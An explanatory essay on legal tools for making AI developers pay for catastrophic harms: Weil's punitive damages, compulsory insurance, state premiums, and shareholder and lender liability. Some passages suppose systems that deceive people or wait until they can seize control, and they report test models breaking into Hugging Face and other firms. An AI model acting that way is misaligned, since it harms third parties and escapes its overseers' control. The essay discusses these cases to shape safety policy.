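Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, worries that punitive damages would help least with the most dangerous systems, because those systems would either be harmless or get away with whatever they did. A very capable system might behave well until it could seize control, and then succeed. Cristian Trout, a researcher who proposes compulsory government insurance instead, also doubts that courts would find many smaller harms that could carry punitive damages. Trout (2024) writes in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that correlates of uninsurable risks "might be difficult to find".

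Weil thinks some dangerous systems would still reveal themselves. A system might aim only to finish one clinical trial, without trying to avoid getting caught afterwards. Another might try to take control too early, perhaps because it expects its developer to retrain it, and harm a few people before someone shuts it down. He also points out that developers need only expect that such warnings would probably happen, even if none do. Ideally, they would then be so careful that no court ever awarded the punitive damages.

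That reply depends on developers expecting smaller accidents. A company that expects its system either to work or to fail completely will not fear a lawsuit over one. Weil concedes this and would consider requiring government approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines, if there were strong reasons to expect few warnings.

Developers could also make warnings rarer without removing the danger. For example, a company might train its system not to deceive patients in clinical trials but fail to stop it from deceiving people when the stakes are higher. Weil calls this "a failure mode I'm worried about". His formula protects against it up to a point. If the firm in the running example cuts the number of warnings per catastrophe from 200 to 100 without making the catastrophe less likely, each award doubles from $24 billion to $48 billion, so the firm saves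 nothing.

The protection fails once the awards exceed the firm's assets. If the firm takes the best level of care, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.2 per cent, and with 200 warnings per catastrophe it expects to pay $9.6 billion a year in punitive damages. If it suppresses 99 per cent of the warnings, each award should be $2,400 billion, but the firm can pay only $200 billion, so its expected payment falls to $0.8 billion a year. Hiding the danger would therefore save the firm $8.8 billion a year. The elasticities in the formula would not help, since they only divide the charge among accidents that still happen.

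### Could a jury estimate the risk?

The size of the award depends on the probability of extinction, which nobody knows how to measure when it is as low as one in a million. At Posner's minimum, *N* would be $600 million if a jury accepted a probability of one in a million and $60 billion if it accepted one in 10,000.

Weil proposes that organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as METR and Apollo Research, examine particular ways in which a system could cause a catastrophe. For each one, they would estimate the chance that the system is capable of it and the chance that the system would do it if it could. If there is a 10 per cent chance that a system could carry out an attack causing $1 trillion of harm, and a 1 per cent chance that it would do so if able, the expected harm is $1 billion. Adding up these expected harms gives a lower bound on *N*, because the testers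 will not have thought of everything.

Trout expects the courts' estimates to be ad hoc, to vary widely and to leave out much of the available information. Weil replies that regulators also have to judge how large a risk is to decide which precautions are worth the cost. Regulators must do so before the system has failed, while a jury can learn from the way it failed. Weil also argues that juries don't need to be accurate in each case, as long as they are not biased on average, because developers respond to the damages they expect to pay.

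The second reply is weaker than it looks, because the jury isn't allowed to use much of what it learns from the accident. Under Weil's proposal, *N* is the risk that a reasonable person would have estimated when the developer trained or deployed the system, given what the developer knew or should have known. The accident can help experts choose which dangers to examine, and it may show what the developer should have noticed, but the jury must not treat the system as riskier merely because it failed.

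The third reply fails when awards come close to the firm's assets. Suppose the right award against the firm with $200 billion is $150 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $50 billion or $250 billion. The awards are correct on average, but the firm can pay at most $200 billion. It pays either $50 billion or $200 billion, an average of $125 billion, which is $25 billion too little.

Trout also argues that punitive damages would send developers "a very oblique and noisy signal" about what to fix, and that developers might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. A legal team that persuades a jury to halve a $24 billion award protects no one, but it saves the firm as much as a precaution that halves the chance of the accident. Any large lawsuit creates this problem, but it is worse when so much of the award depends on a probability that experts can dispute indefinitely.

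Ramakrishnan's warning that lawsuits discourage developers from investigating risks applies especially to punitive damages, because courts can already award them when there is evidence that a company knew of a danger. Weil's standard counts what a developer should have known, so deliberate ignorance would be no defence. But if a developer never ran a test, plaintiffs would find it hard to prove what it would have shown.

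### Would the courts allow it?

Under existing American law, a court can award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, and recklessness is much worse than ordinary carelessness. A developer that took every known precaution would therefore owe only compensation, however large a risk remained. But Ramakrishnan suggests that a company would expose itself to punitive damages if it defended the release of a dangerous model by arguing that it had been unable to make the model safer.

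Weil wants to drop the requirement of outrageous conduct. Calandrillo (2012) had already argued on economic grounds that punitive damages should make up for the times a defendant escaped liability, even if its conduct wasn't outrageous, and that very large awards based only on moral outrage can deter too much. Courts have not adopted this view. Weil notes that they didn't follow Polinsky and Shavell either, whom he considers much more prestigious than himself. He thinks this is partly because many lawyers believe punitive damages should express society's disapproval, which makes little sense when the defendant did nothing wrong. He therefore puts more hope in legislatures, which can change the rule by statute.

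A statute can't override the Constitution, however, and the US Supreme Court has held that excessive punitive damages violate the right to due process. In *BMW v Gore* (1996), a man whose new car turned out to have been repainted won $4,000 in compensation, and the Alabama courts allowed him $2 million in punitive damages. The Supreme Court rejected the punitive award, which was 500 times the compensation. In *State Farm v Campbell* (2003), it rejected $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be acceptable.

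The patients in Weil's example would receive punitive damages of 200 times their compensation. If the courts allowed only nine times their compensation, the developer would pay $90 million in punitive damages for a risk worth $2 billion. Trout calls the proposal an unprecedented use of punitive damages that may violate due process and would require a major change across all of tort law. Weil accepts that courts dislike high multiples but notes that some precedents allow them. He also argues that the Supreme Court is partly concerned with fair notice, which a statute could provide by setting out in advance what developers might have to pay.

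Notice would not remove another limit. In *Philip Morris v Williams* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a jury may not use punitive damages to punish a defendant for harming people outside the lawsuit. Juries may consider harm the defendant could have caused but didn't, but only to the plaintiff. Almost all of *N* is potential harm to other people. At the official value of a life, a one in a million chance of extinction is an expected loss of $13.70 for each patient, compared with $600 million for humanity at Posner's minimum. This seems a more serious obstacle than the ratio, because the purpose of the scheme is to charge for harm to everyone else.

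### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models and data. According to Fortune (2026), the attack lasted from 9 to 13 July, and most of the models' 17,600 actions failed. The attack is probably the closest real case to the accidents Weil has in mind, because the models did something OpenAI had not intended and harmed a company that had no part in the test.

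The compensable harm was mainly the cost of responding to the intrusion. Cameron reports in *The five-day gap* that Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and hired outside forensic specialists. It could claim those costs and perhaps lost business, and users who could prove the intrusion harmed them might also have a claim. Mondaq notes that the American computer-fraud statute fits badly because it requires intent, and nobody at OpenAI intended the attack. Negligence fits better, because OpenAI chose to run the models with some safeguards switched off in an environment that didn't contain them. Hugging Face might therefore win compensation without strict liability, but it would still have to prove recklessness to get punitive damages, unless the law changed as Weil proposes.

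A court applying his formula would have to estimate the chance that a test of this kind would end in catastrophe, given what OpenAI knew or should have known beforehand. Suppose Hugging Face lost $20 million. If the jury put the chance of a $5 trillion catastrophe at 1 in 100,000, *N* would be $50 million, or 2.5 times the compensation, a ratio the Supreme Court might accept. If it put the chance at 1 in 1,000, *N* would be $5 billion, or 250 times the compensation. The absence of a catastrophe would not settle which figure was right. The jury would also have to decide whether better containment would have reduced the larger danger as much as it reduced the chance of this intrusion. Containment probably would do so for a system that escapes and attacks other computers, but not for one that people misuse after its release.

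When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it could say that an autonomous AI system was responsible but not whose it was, so it did not yet know whom to sue. Lowenstein Sandler's *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents* reports that OpenAI found evidence in its own logs over the weekend of 18 July and notified Hugging Face on 20 July, after Hugging Face had gone to the FBI. Polinsky and Shavell had this situation in mind, in which an injurer has a real chance of escaping liability. But a developer would also have a much stronger reason to stay silent if admitting responsibility could cost it $5 billion instead of $20 million.

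*Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* (Minnesota Lawyer, 2026) reports similar incidents: Anthropic's models had breached three companies since April, and one of Meta's had hacked another company during testing. This somewhat supports Weil's view that dangerous systems will produce warnings, at least for cyberattacks. However, a warning counts towards the scheme only if it leads to a payment, and Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, has said he has no plans to sue over the OpenAI breach. A share of a very large award might persuade more victims to sue, though less so if most of the money went to a safety fund. If only one victim in ten sued, 200 warning incidents per catastrophe would produce 20 awards, and each would again have to be $240 billion.

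## Can compulsory insurance or minimum assets close the gap?

Punitive damages fail when the developer cannot pay them, so lawmakers might instead require developers to be able to pay before they start. Such rules are common in other fields. Drivers, construction firms, banks and companies that transport hazardous waste often have to hold a minimum amount of assets or carry liability insurance (Shavell 2005, *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*). Liability insurance pays the damages a court awards against the policyholder, in return for a regular premium.

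### Why a firm that cannot pay does not insure

A firm that could cause more harm than it can pay for has little reason to buy insurance, because most of the premium would cover losses it would never bear. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 might cause $100,000 of harm. If he bought full cover, 70 per cent of the premium would go towards the $70,000 he could not have paid himself. For the firm in the running example, which has $200 billion and could cause a $5 trillion accident, that share is 96 per cent.

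Without insurance, the firm spends $1 billion a year on care and expects to lose $2 billion, a total of $3 billion. Full insurance at a fair price, meaning a premium equal to the expected claims, would raise that total to at least $19 billion. A smaller policy would not help the firm either, because unless it covered about $4.8 trillion, an accident would still take everything the firm owned and the whole payout would go to the victims. Shavell proves that a risk-neutral firm in this position buys no insurance, while a risk-averse one buys it only if its assets exceed a critical level.

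Large companies buy liability insurance partly because most claims against them are small enough for them to pay, and because insurers handle claims and advise on safety. But these companies have no financial reason to extend that cover to accidents that would bankrupt them.

### What happens if the law requires insurance

Suppose the law requires the firm to insure the full $5 trillion. If the insurer can observe how much the firm spends on care, *x*, it will charge a premium equal to the expected harm at that level of care, *100/(1 + x)*. The firm then minimizes *x + 100/(1 + x)*, which is also the total cost to society. It spends $9 billion on care and pays a premium of $10 billion. Insurance makes the firm bear the whole expected harm by spreading the cost over many years.

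If the insurer cannot observe how much care the firm takes, the premium does not depend on it. The firm also loses nothing in an accident, so it spends nothing on care. This is an extreme case of moral hazard, the tendency of insured people to take less care because someone else will pay. The insurer expects the firm to take no care, so it charges a premium of $100 billion.

The table compares these outcomes, in billions of dollars a year. The last row shows a variant in which the firm pays first from its own assets and insurance covers only the rest.

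| Arrangement | Firm's care | Premium | Yearly chance of an accident | Expected cost to society | Firm enters if benefit exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | 1 | – | 1% | 51 | 3 |
| Full cover, insurer observes care | 9 | 10 | 0.2% | 19 | 19 |
| Full cover, insurer cannot observe care | 0 | 100 | 2% | 100 | 100 |
| Own assets pay first, insurer cannot observe care | 0.7 | 58 | 1.2% | 60 | 60 |

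If premiums don't depend on how careful a firm is, insurance doubles the chance of an accident, but it also keeps firms out of activities that aren't worth the risk. If an activity is worth $10 billion a year, for example, a firm facing a $100 billion premium stays out, while an uninsured firm goes ahead. If the activity is worth $120 billion, the firm enters either way, and society gains $69 billion without the insurance but only $20 billion with it.

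Care falls to zero only if the insurer pays from the first dollar. Shavell found that most of the statutes he examined let a firm count its own assets towards the required amount. Under such a statute, the firm in the example would still lose everything in an accident. Its care would fall only from 1 to 0.7, because paying the premium would leave it with $142 billion to lose instead of $200 billion. If it paid the premium out of profits it would otherwise have distributed to shareholders, its care would stay at 1. A law that made developers pay from their own assets before the insurer paid would therefore avoid most of the moral hazard, while the premium would still charge them for harm beyond those assets.

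A government could instead ban liability insurance, as the Soviet Union did, so that firms had more to fear from an accident. A ban might make a risk-averse firm more careful if it would otherwise have bought insurance. It would have no effect in the running example, where the firm would not buy insurance anyway.

### What a minimum-asset rule does

A minimum-asset rule lets a firm engage in a risky activity only if it owns at least a set amount. Nobody has to price the risk, but the rule can exclude firms that ought to take part. Shavell imagines a chemical plant that could cause several million dollars of harm, although the expected harm is only about $100,000. Requiring its owner to have $2 million would exclude people who were willing to pay the $100,000 and might have run the plant fairly carefully.

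A rule requiring developers to hold assets equal to the full harm of the $5 trillion accident would shut down the industry. Anthropic's market value in early December was about a third of that amount. If the activity is worth $60 billion a year to the firm with $200 billion in assets, society gains $9 billion a year when the firm operates uninsured, $41 billion when it operates with insurance priced according to its care, and nothing when the rule keeps it from operating.

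Shavell proves that the best minimum asset requirement is always below the full harm. In the running example, a firm with $2.45 trillion spends 6 on care and costs society about 20, close to the lowest possible cost of 19. Excluding this firm benefits society only if the activity is worth between 13 and 20 to the firm, and harms society if the activity is worth more. The case for exclusion is strongest for firms with almost no assets, since they take the least care and will enter for the smallest benefit. A modest minimum might therefore keep a start-up with $100 million out of the most dangerous work.

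In Shavell's main model, the minimum-asset rule doesn't make the remaining firms more careful. But a firm that raises money to meet the minimum has more to lose, so it takes more care. A firm that increased its reachable assets from $200 billion to $500 billion would raise its spending on care from 1 to about 2.2, and the yearly cost to society would fall from 51 to about 34. The extra money would have to stay where accident victims could reach it. For Anthropic, this might require a separate trust, because its computing suppliers could otherwise claim a large part of the money in a bankruptcy.

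When insurers can observe how much care a company takes, the best insurance requirement always does better than the best minimum-asset rule. When they can't, either may be better. Shavell adds that an insurance requirement need not wrongly exclude companies that can borrow against their expected profits to pay the premium. He therefore considers full compulsory cover desirable for companies whose victims are outsiders, as long as insurers can observe the companies' care.

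### Could an insurer tell how careful an AI developer is?

Insurers can monitor and influence a policyholder's care by inspecting its premises, charging it more if its record is poor, requiring particular precautions and making it pay part of each loss. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) asks when these efforts outweigh moral hazard, so that insurance reduces harm overall. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an insurance business that would benefit from compulsory insurance, but he also collects many examples of insurance failing to reduce harm.

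Insurance has a mixed record of reducing harm. Trout cites a study in which safer American drivers were more likely to let insurers monitor them, and those who did became 30 per cent safer. Insurance also seems to have reduced catastrophic pollution, such as leaks from storage tanks, but it had little benefit for frequent, minor pollution and sometimes increased the harm. This is encouraging for catastrophic AI risk, although AI developers are much harder to inspect than storage tanks.

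An insurer can also save money by helping its customers avoid liability rather than accidents. Trout writes that the legal scholar Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers, which cover losses from hacking and data breaches, hired lawyers who kept damaging information hidden. Under strict liability, a firm has less reason to hide evidence of carelessness, because it must pay for harm it causes whether or not it was careless. But it may still benefit from hiding evidence of what caused the harm.

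A negligence rule creates another problem if one insurer covers the whole industry. Courts often judge whether a firm was careful by comparing it with its competitors. The insurer could reduce its payouts by keeping the industry's usual standard of care low, and would have less reason to pay for research that raised it. Strict liability also removes this motive.

Schwarcz and Wolff conclude from the example of cyber insurance that insurers will struggle to price the risk of an individual AI company. As Trout describes their argument, premiums would depend mostly on easily checked facts, such as the scale of a company's operations and the industries that use its products. A developer that invested heavily in safety might therefore pay as much as a careless one of the same size.

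Trout replies that crude premiums could still stop developers from expanding too fast, even if the premiums didn't make developers more careful. Insurers could also require specific precautions without knowing exactly how much each one reduced the risk. Cyber insurers, for example, often refuse to cover companies that don't ask staff for a second proof of identity when they log in. This works when experts know which precautions are effective, but they know much less about which ones would prevent an advanced AI system from escaping human control.

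Past claims are an especially poor guide to AI because the technology changes quickly. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) notes that the length of the tasks AI agents can complete alone doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, it would increase eightfold during a one-year policy. The report, many of whose authors work in insurance, recommends basing premiums partly on tests of how well a system performs, similar to the tests in which companies hire people to try to break into their computers.

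An insurer could learn a lot about a customer-service agent from such tests, but less about a frontier developer, whose care also includes how well it protects its models from theft and whether it delays a release when staff raise concerns. To judge these, the insurer would need access to the company's internal records and staff.

Insurers may not yet be good at judging how careful companies are with AI, even companies that only use it. Trout and colleagues report that nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's of London thought their customers managed AI risks adequately. In a separate survey, only one business in five said it had a mature system for overseeing autonomous agents. The two surveys covered different people and questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many underwriters are too confident.

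Even a well-informed insurer has to estimate the chance of something that has never happened. Trout finds that insurers have priced rare catastrophes, including nuclear accidents, fairly well when they had anticipated them. Life insurers had planned for a pandemic and coped with COVID-19, but insurers that covered businesses against interruptions had not foreseen long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, ordinary commercial policies typically covered terrorism at no extra charge.

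Insurers have at least heard of the main ways AI might cause a catastrophe, so they are better placed than they were before those attacks. But an insurer usually enters a new market by selling small policies and adjusting the price as claims arrive, which it cannot do if the first serious claim might bankrupt it.

### Which AI risks do insurers cover now?

Insurers already cover some of the ordinary risks of AI. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. They sorted the threats into four groups:

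- Some insurers explicitly cover certain AI failures, such as false statements by a chatbot or the gradual loss of accuracy known as model drift.
- Older policies may cover an AI-related loss without mentioning AI, which insurers call silent cover. If a criminal uses a faked video of an executive to steal money, for example, a company might claim under its crime insurance.
- Some policies now exclude AI-related losses.
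- Private insurers can't easily cover some risks in their usual way, above all the failure of one AI model on which many customers depend.

The comparison relies on public statements, and an insurer's advertising may promise more coverage than its contract provides. The comparison is therefore better evidence of what insurers say they want to cover than of what they would pay.

Exclusions for AI are becoming more common. Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, has written clauses that exclude generative AI claims from general liability policies. These clauses clarify what a policy covers but leave businesses uninsured for those claims.

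Catastrophes were largely uninsured even before these exclusions. Trout says existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and critical infrastructure failures. They also limit how much the insurer pays for each claim. Voluntary insurance therefore gives developers little extra reason to prevent accidents whose damages would exceed their assets.

### Could the insurance industry pay?

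An insurer can promise to pay out more than it owns because its customers rarely all claim at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of losing $100 million in a year. If the losses are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten claims, worth $1 billion, and more than 20 claims are very unlikely. But if all the companies use the same AI model and any failure would affect them all, the insurer has a 1 per cent chance of owing $100 billion. The average loss is the same, but to be safe the insurer now needs $100 billion instead of about $2 billion.

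This problem is serious for AI because three companies supply the models behind more than 80 per cent of deployments, according to Trout and colleagues. Leung and colleagues consider this concentration the one AI risk that is new to insurers. They quote Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who said insurers might absorb a very large loss at one customer but could not readily price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" spread across many customers.

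Anthropic has warned that the insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Companies list many unlikely dangers when they sell shares, but the industry's finances support this warning. Trout estimates that no company can buy more than about $20 billion of commercial liability cover, even by combining several policies. American property and liability insurers had a combined surplus (their assets minus what they owed) of about $1.1 trillion. That surplus also has to back home, car and business insurance, and even all of it would cover less than a quarter of a $5 trillion accident.

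If the firm with $200 billion had to buy $20 billion of cover, with a premium based on its care, its spending on care would rise only from 1 to 1.1. The yearly cost to society would fall from 51 to about 49. The policy's limited size would matter more than how well the insurer could observe the firm, since even perfect monitoring would make the firm pay for only another 0.4 per cent of the harm.

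The same policy would make far more difference to a small company. A start-up with $100 million could pay for only 5 per cent of a $2 billion accident, while insurance could cover all of it. Trout expects insurance to largely solve the judgment-proof problem for smaller AI firms but not for the largest developers. Compulsory insurance is most useful for harms that exceed the developer's assets but not the insurance market's capacity.

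Trout still wants the largest developers to insure against specified catastrophes, with cover of at least about $2 billion each. From conversations with insurers, he expects a few of them to offer several hundred million dollars of cover at a yearly premium of 6 to 10 per cent of the maximum payout. A 10 per cent premium would be fair only if the insurer expected to pay the maximum about once every ten years. He expects companies would struggle to find any cover above $500 million.

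He therefore proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. If they refused, the government would make existing insurers pool the risk. Large developers could not meet the requirement through a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. A captive would mostly pay claims with the parent's own money, and would have little reason to challenge the parent's safety decisions.

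A $2 billion policy would add only 1 per cent to what victims could collect from the firm with $200 billion. Most of the benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and safety research. But the insurer would lose only $2 billion in a $5 trillion accident, so it would have the same incentive problem as a firm that cannot pay in full. It would have no financial reason to demand a precaution that reduced the damage but still left more than $2 billion of it.

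Trout thinks this matters less than it seems, because he expects insurers and developers to take much the same precautions against any accident above a certain size. He may be right about precautions such as better protection against theft, which could prevent accidents of any size. He is less likely to be right about delaying a profitable release. A developer and an insurer with $2 billion at stake might sensibly accept a risk that would be unacceptable if they had to pay trillions.

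### Catastrophe bonds and the state as insurer

Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from investors outside the insurance industry. Investors put money into a separate fund and receive regular payments unless a specified disaster happens. If it does, they lose some or all of their money, which goes towards the damage. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has used such bonds for earthquake insurance.

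The money is already in the fund, so it remains available even if the developer goes bankrupt. A bond can also encourage care if investors can see how risky the developer is. Investors in a $50 billion bond need at least $500 million a year to cover their expected losses if the annual chance of a disaster is 1 per cent, but only $100 million if it is 0.2 per cent. The safer developer would therefore save $400 million a year. This incentive is useful but modest, because the bond covers only 1 per cent of a $5 trillion accident.

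Such bonds also work less well for AI than for earthquakes. An earthquake bond's payout can depend on the strength of the tremor, which scientists can measure within hours, while people might argue for years about whether an AI system caused a disaster. Investors like earthquake bonds partly because earthquakes rarely coincide with a stock market crash, whereas a serious AI accident might cause one. Trout and colleagues warn that a catastrophe with $100 billion of direct damage could cost the economy several trillion dollars if it led to a wider slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew their cover.

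A government can raise more money than any insurer because it can tax and borrow. It could let private insurers pay the first part of a large loss and cover the rest itself. Developers' spending on care would depend on what the government charged them. If it charged the firm in the running example a fair premium that reflected its care, the firm would spend 9 on care, just as it would with full private insurance. If the government paid the victims without charging the firm, that spending would stay at 1. If it also rescued the firm from bankruptcy, the spending would fall to zero.

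A developer that the economy had come to depend on might expect a government rescue even if no law promised one. Charging it an explicit premium would at least make it pay for that protection in advance.

### Charging for a harm that nobody can insure

No insurance can compensate anyone for a terminal harm such as human extinction. The money in a bond fund would be worthless, and no government would exist to pay what it had promised.

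Unlike damages, a premium is due before anything goes wrong. Trout argued in 2024 that the state could charge developers for risks that no private insurer could cover. In his 2025 article, he explains that for truly existential risks, the premium would in effect be a Pigouvian tax rather than insurance. Such a tax equals the harm an activity is expected to cause other people. The government could spend the money on safety research or on preparing for disruption from AI.

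Only the state could impose such a charge. No one would file a claim after extinction, so a private insurer would have no cost to recover. If it charged for the risk anyway, a competitor could offer the same policy for less. Bond investors would not ask for higher payments either, since they would lose everything if humanity went extinct, whether or not they had bought the bond.

In the earlier example, the same weakness could cause either a $100 billion accident or a terminal one, and the yearly chance of the terminal accident is *0.001/(1 + x)*. Liability for the smaller accident alone makes the firm spend $2 billion on care. If extinction is valued at Posner's minimum of $600 trillion, the state would charge a premium of *600/(1 + x)*, in billions of dollars. The firm would then spend about $24 billion on care, the best level for society, and pay a premium of another $24 billion.

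This charge doesn't depend on smaller accidents happening first, which is its main advantage over Weil's punitive damages. It also avoids the constitutional limits on those damages and the need to find a victim willing to sue. But someone still has to estimate the chance of extinction without any accident to learn from. Trout suggests that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, might help governments set premiums, though he thinks they need much more work. Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so people would have to bet on some earlier event that made extinction more likely.

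The estimate doesn't have to be accurate to be useful. If officials estimated the danger at a tenth of its true size, the firm in the example would still spend about $7 billion on care, more than three times what it spends without the charge. But an estimate that is far too high could shut down valuable work.

Officials would also have to observe how much care the firm takes. If they could not, the firm would continue to spend $2 billion on care, and the state would have to charge it about $200 billion a year for the remaining risk. Few activities are worth that much, so the premium would work much like a ban.

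## Can a developer's owners, lenders and partners be made to pay?

The law could let accident victims collect from those who already profit from the developer, such as its shareholders, parent company, lenders and business partners, instead of from an insurer. In the running example, increasing the assets available to victims from $200 billion to $1.25 trillion leads the firm to raise its spending on care from 1 to 4. That is still below the best level of 9, but it cuts the yearly cost to society from $51 billion to $24 billion. Making more parties liable helps only if the courts still function after the harm.

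### Shareholders

Limited liability protects shareholders from everyone the company owes money. A bank or supplier can charge more for accepting the risk of not being paid, but a bystander whom the company injures never agreed to that risk. *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (Hansmann and Kraakman, 1991) therefore proposes keeping limited liability for contracts and abolishing it for torts. If damages exceeded the company's assets, each shareholder would owe a part of the remainder proportional to their stake.

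Partnerships follow a harsher rule, joint and several liability, which lets victims collect the whole debt from any one partner. Hansmann and Kraakman give the example of an investor who owns 5 per cent of a hotel company whose other owners have little money. If a fire causes $200 million more damage than the company can pay for, the investor could owe the full $200 million under the partnership rule but $10 million under their proportionate rule. Under the proportionate rule, victims aren't fully compensated when some owners can't pay their share. But shareholders don't have to investigate each other's wealth, and a share is worth about the same to every buyer, so the stock market can work normally. California had a proportionate rule until 1931.

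A diversified investor could afford her part of a $5 trillion accident. Suppose she has savings of $100,000, including $5,000 of Anthropic shares bought when the company was worth $1.63 trillion. If the company could pay $200 billion of the damages, she would lose her $5,000 and owe about $14,700 more. After a $50 trillion accident, she would owe about $153,000, more than all her savings. The worst AI accidents could lead to judgments of more than five times the developer's value, although Hansmann and Kraakman thought even a catastrophic judgment against a public company was unlikely to exceed about five times its value.

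Shareholder liability could deter accidents even if many shareholders never paid. If victims could collect only half of the missing $4.8 trillion, the firm in the running example would have $2.6 trillion available to pay damages and would spend $6.2 billion a year on care. The cost to society would be about $20 billion a year, close to the minimum of $19 billion. This assumes that managers respond to the share price, which would fall if investors thought the company was taking large risks. Hansmann and Kraakman reply to doubters that if shareholders had no influence over managers, making the company itself pay damages would achieve little either.

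Shareholders would try to sell as soon as they heard of an accident. The proposal therefore holds liable whoever owns shares on the earliest of three dates: when victims file their claims, when managers learn that claims are very likely, or when the company dissolves without a successor. Anyone who buys shares later owes nothing for that accident. This would work well for a sudden, public disaster but less well for damage that stays hidden for years, because the shareholders who profited from the risk could sell before anyone discovered the damage.

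Before any accident, shares might also move to owners with nothing to lose, whom Hansmann and Kraakman call "high rollers". In 1990 a Texas oil trader offered to own refiners' oil while it was at sea, for a fee of at least 20 cents a barrel. He planned to sell his American property and move to Switzerland, where American courts could not reach his assets. Hansmann and Kraakman doubt that many people are rich enough to finance a chemical plant, have little other wealth to lose and would risk bankruptcy; even fewer could buy a frontier developer.

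In *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, Hansmann and Kraakman answer two critics, Janet Cooper Alexander and Joseph Grundfest. Alexander argued that existing rules on jurisdiction would stop an individual state from adopting unlimited liability, though Congress could. Grundfest argued that large investors beyond the reach of American courts, not just reckless individuals, could buy the shares, and would pay more for them than investors who might owe damages. Grundfest's objection seems the more serious one for AI developers, which raise money all over the world.

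LoPucki's *Against Limited Liability* proposes instead to make whoever controls a company liable for its torts, even if they own no shares. Victims could usually enforce this in one lawsuit instead of thousands. The rule puts pressure on the person who makes the decisions, but it adds little money if the controller is an individual. A controller with $50 billion would raise the firm's level of care only from 1 to about 1.2.

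### Parent companies

Courts occasionally make a company's owner pay its debts, which lawyers call piercing the corporate veil. They usually do so only if the owner treated the company's money as his own or used the company to cheat creditors. They often won't do so just because the owner gave the company very little money. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian hurt by a New York taxi sued a man who had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum legal insurance. The state's highest court held that this arrangement alone did not make the owner liable.

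A parent company is also liable for what it does itself. Under *Bestfoods*, for example, it must pay for pollution from a plant that it ran. If a parent's own staff decide how to train and release an AI model, the parent may therefore be liable even if a subsidiary formally owns the model.

A company that hires a contractor is usually not liable for the contractor's accidents, but American courts make an exception for abnormally dangerous work. If a statute put frontier AI training in that category, a large company could not escape liability by hiring a small contractor to do it. The exception would not apply to an investor that only bought shares in the contractor.

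A simple reform would make parent companies pay for all their subsidiaries' torts. Hansmann and Kraakman object that a parent could avoid a rule about wholly owned subsidiaries by selling 5 per cent of the shares. If the rule covered every majority stake, the parent could keep 49 per cent and still control the company. They conclude that only a general rule for all shareholders would work. A test based on control, like LoPucki's, would stop parents from avoiding liability by selling shares while keeping control, but courts would have to decide who was really in control.

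Some evidence from the American hazardous waste industry suggests that making more parties liable can help. A 1976 law required waste companies to hold minimum assets or insurance, and the Superfund law of 1980 made some of their customers, lenders and parent companies liable too. According to Hansmann and Kraakman, many small, poorly funded firms were replaced by fewer, larger ones with more capital. However, their account relies heavily on one unpublished paper, and they reject another scholar's view that Superfund had the opposite effect. The two laws also worked together, so it is hard to tell how much the wider liability contributed.

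### Lenders

A bank can refuse to finance a dangerous project or insist on precautions. Some American courts held lenders liable for clean-up costs under Superfund, and borrowers in many industries then found it almost impossible to get a loan without paying for an environmental audit, according to *The Law of Environmental Lender Liability*. Courts disagreed about what a lender had to do to become liable. In 1996 Congress protected most lenders that don't take part in management.

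*How Liable Should a Lender Be?* (Pitchford 1995) shows that lender liability can also increase the number of accidents when the borrower cannot pay for the harm. The lender charges more for its loans to cover the damages it might owe. The borrower's owners then keep less of the profit when nothing goes wrong, so they have less to lose in an accident and less reason to prevent one.

Suppose a lender had to pay the $4.8 trillion that the firm in the running example could not pay, and the lender could not observe the firm's care. The extra interest it charged would have the same effect as the premium for insurance that pays only after the firm's own assets run out, so the firm's care would again fall from 1 to about 0.7. No bank could pay $4.8 trillion, but a smaller liability would also reduce the firm's care.

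As with insurance, the firm would spend 9 on care if the lender could observe that care and charge safer borrowers less. Boyer and Laffont, in *Environmental Risks and Bank Liability*, likewise find that full bank liability works when the bank knows everything about the firm's activities. When the bank doesn't, full liability can leave worthwhile projects without finance, and making the bank pay for only part of the harm works better.

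Pitchford also finds that partial liability is the most efficient rule, matched only by one that requires owners to invest enough of their own money. In his 2001 reply to critics, he accepts that the harmful effect is weaker when the lender is rich or has strong bargaining power. The large technology companies that finance AI developers fit that description better than an ordinary bank does.

Borrowing can also shield a firm's money from victims without any new liability rule. Suppose the firm with $200 billion borrows $150 billion against its assets and pays the cash to shareholders. The secured lender has first claim on the assets after an accident, so the owners have only $50 billion left to lose. The firm then spends nothing on care, and the yearly chance of an accident doubles to 2 per cent. The owners' expected cost falls by $2 billion a year, while the cost to society rises by $49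 billion.

Che and Spier (2008), in *Strategic Judgment Proofing*, show that firms borrow too much in this way, but that a firm that needs to raise a fixed sum will be more careful if it uses secured debt than if it uses unsecured debt or sells shares to outsiders. A secured lender charges little because it expects repayment even after an accident, which leaves the owners with more to lose. Paying victims before all lenders would stop the excessive borrowing, but it would also make loans more expensive and the firm less careful. They find that making lenders liable is worse still. Their preferred rule would let firms borrow on secured terms up to a limit, and lenders beyond that limit would be repaid only after the victims.

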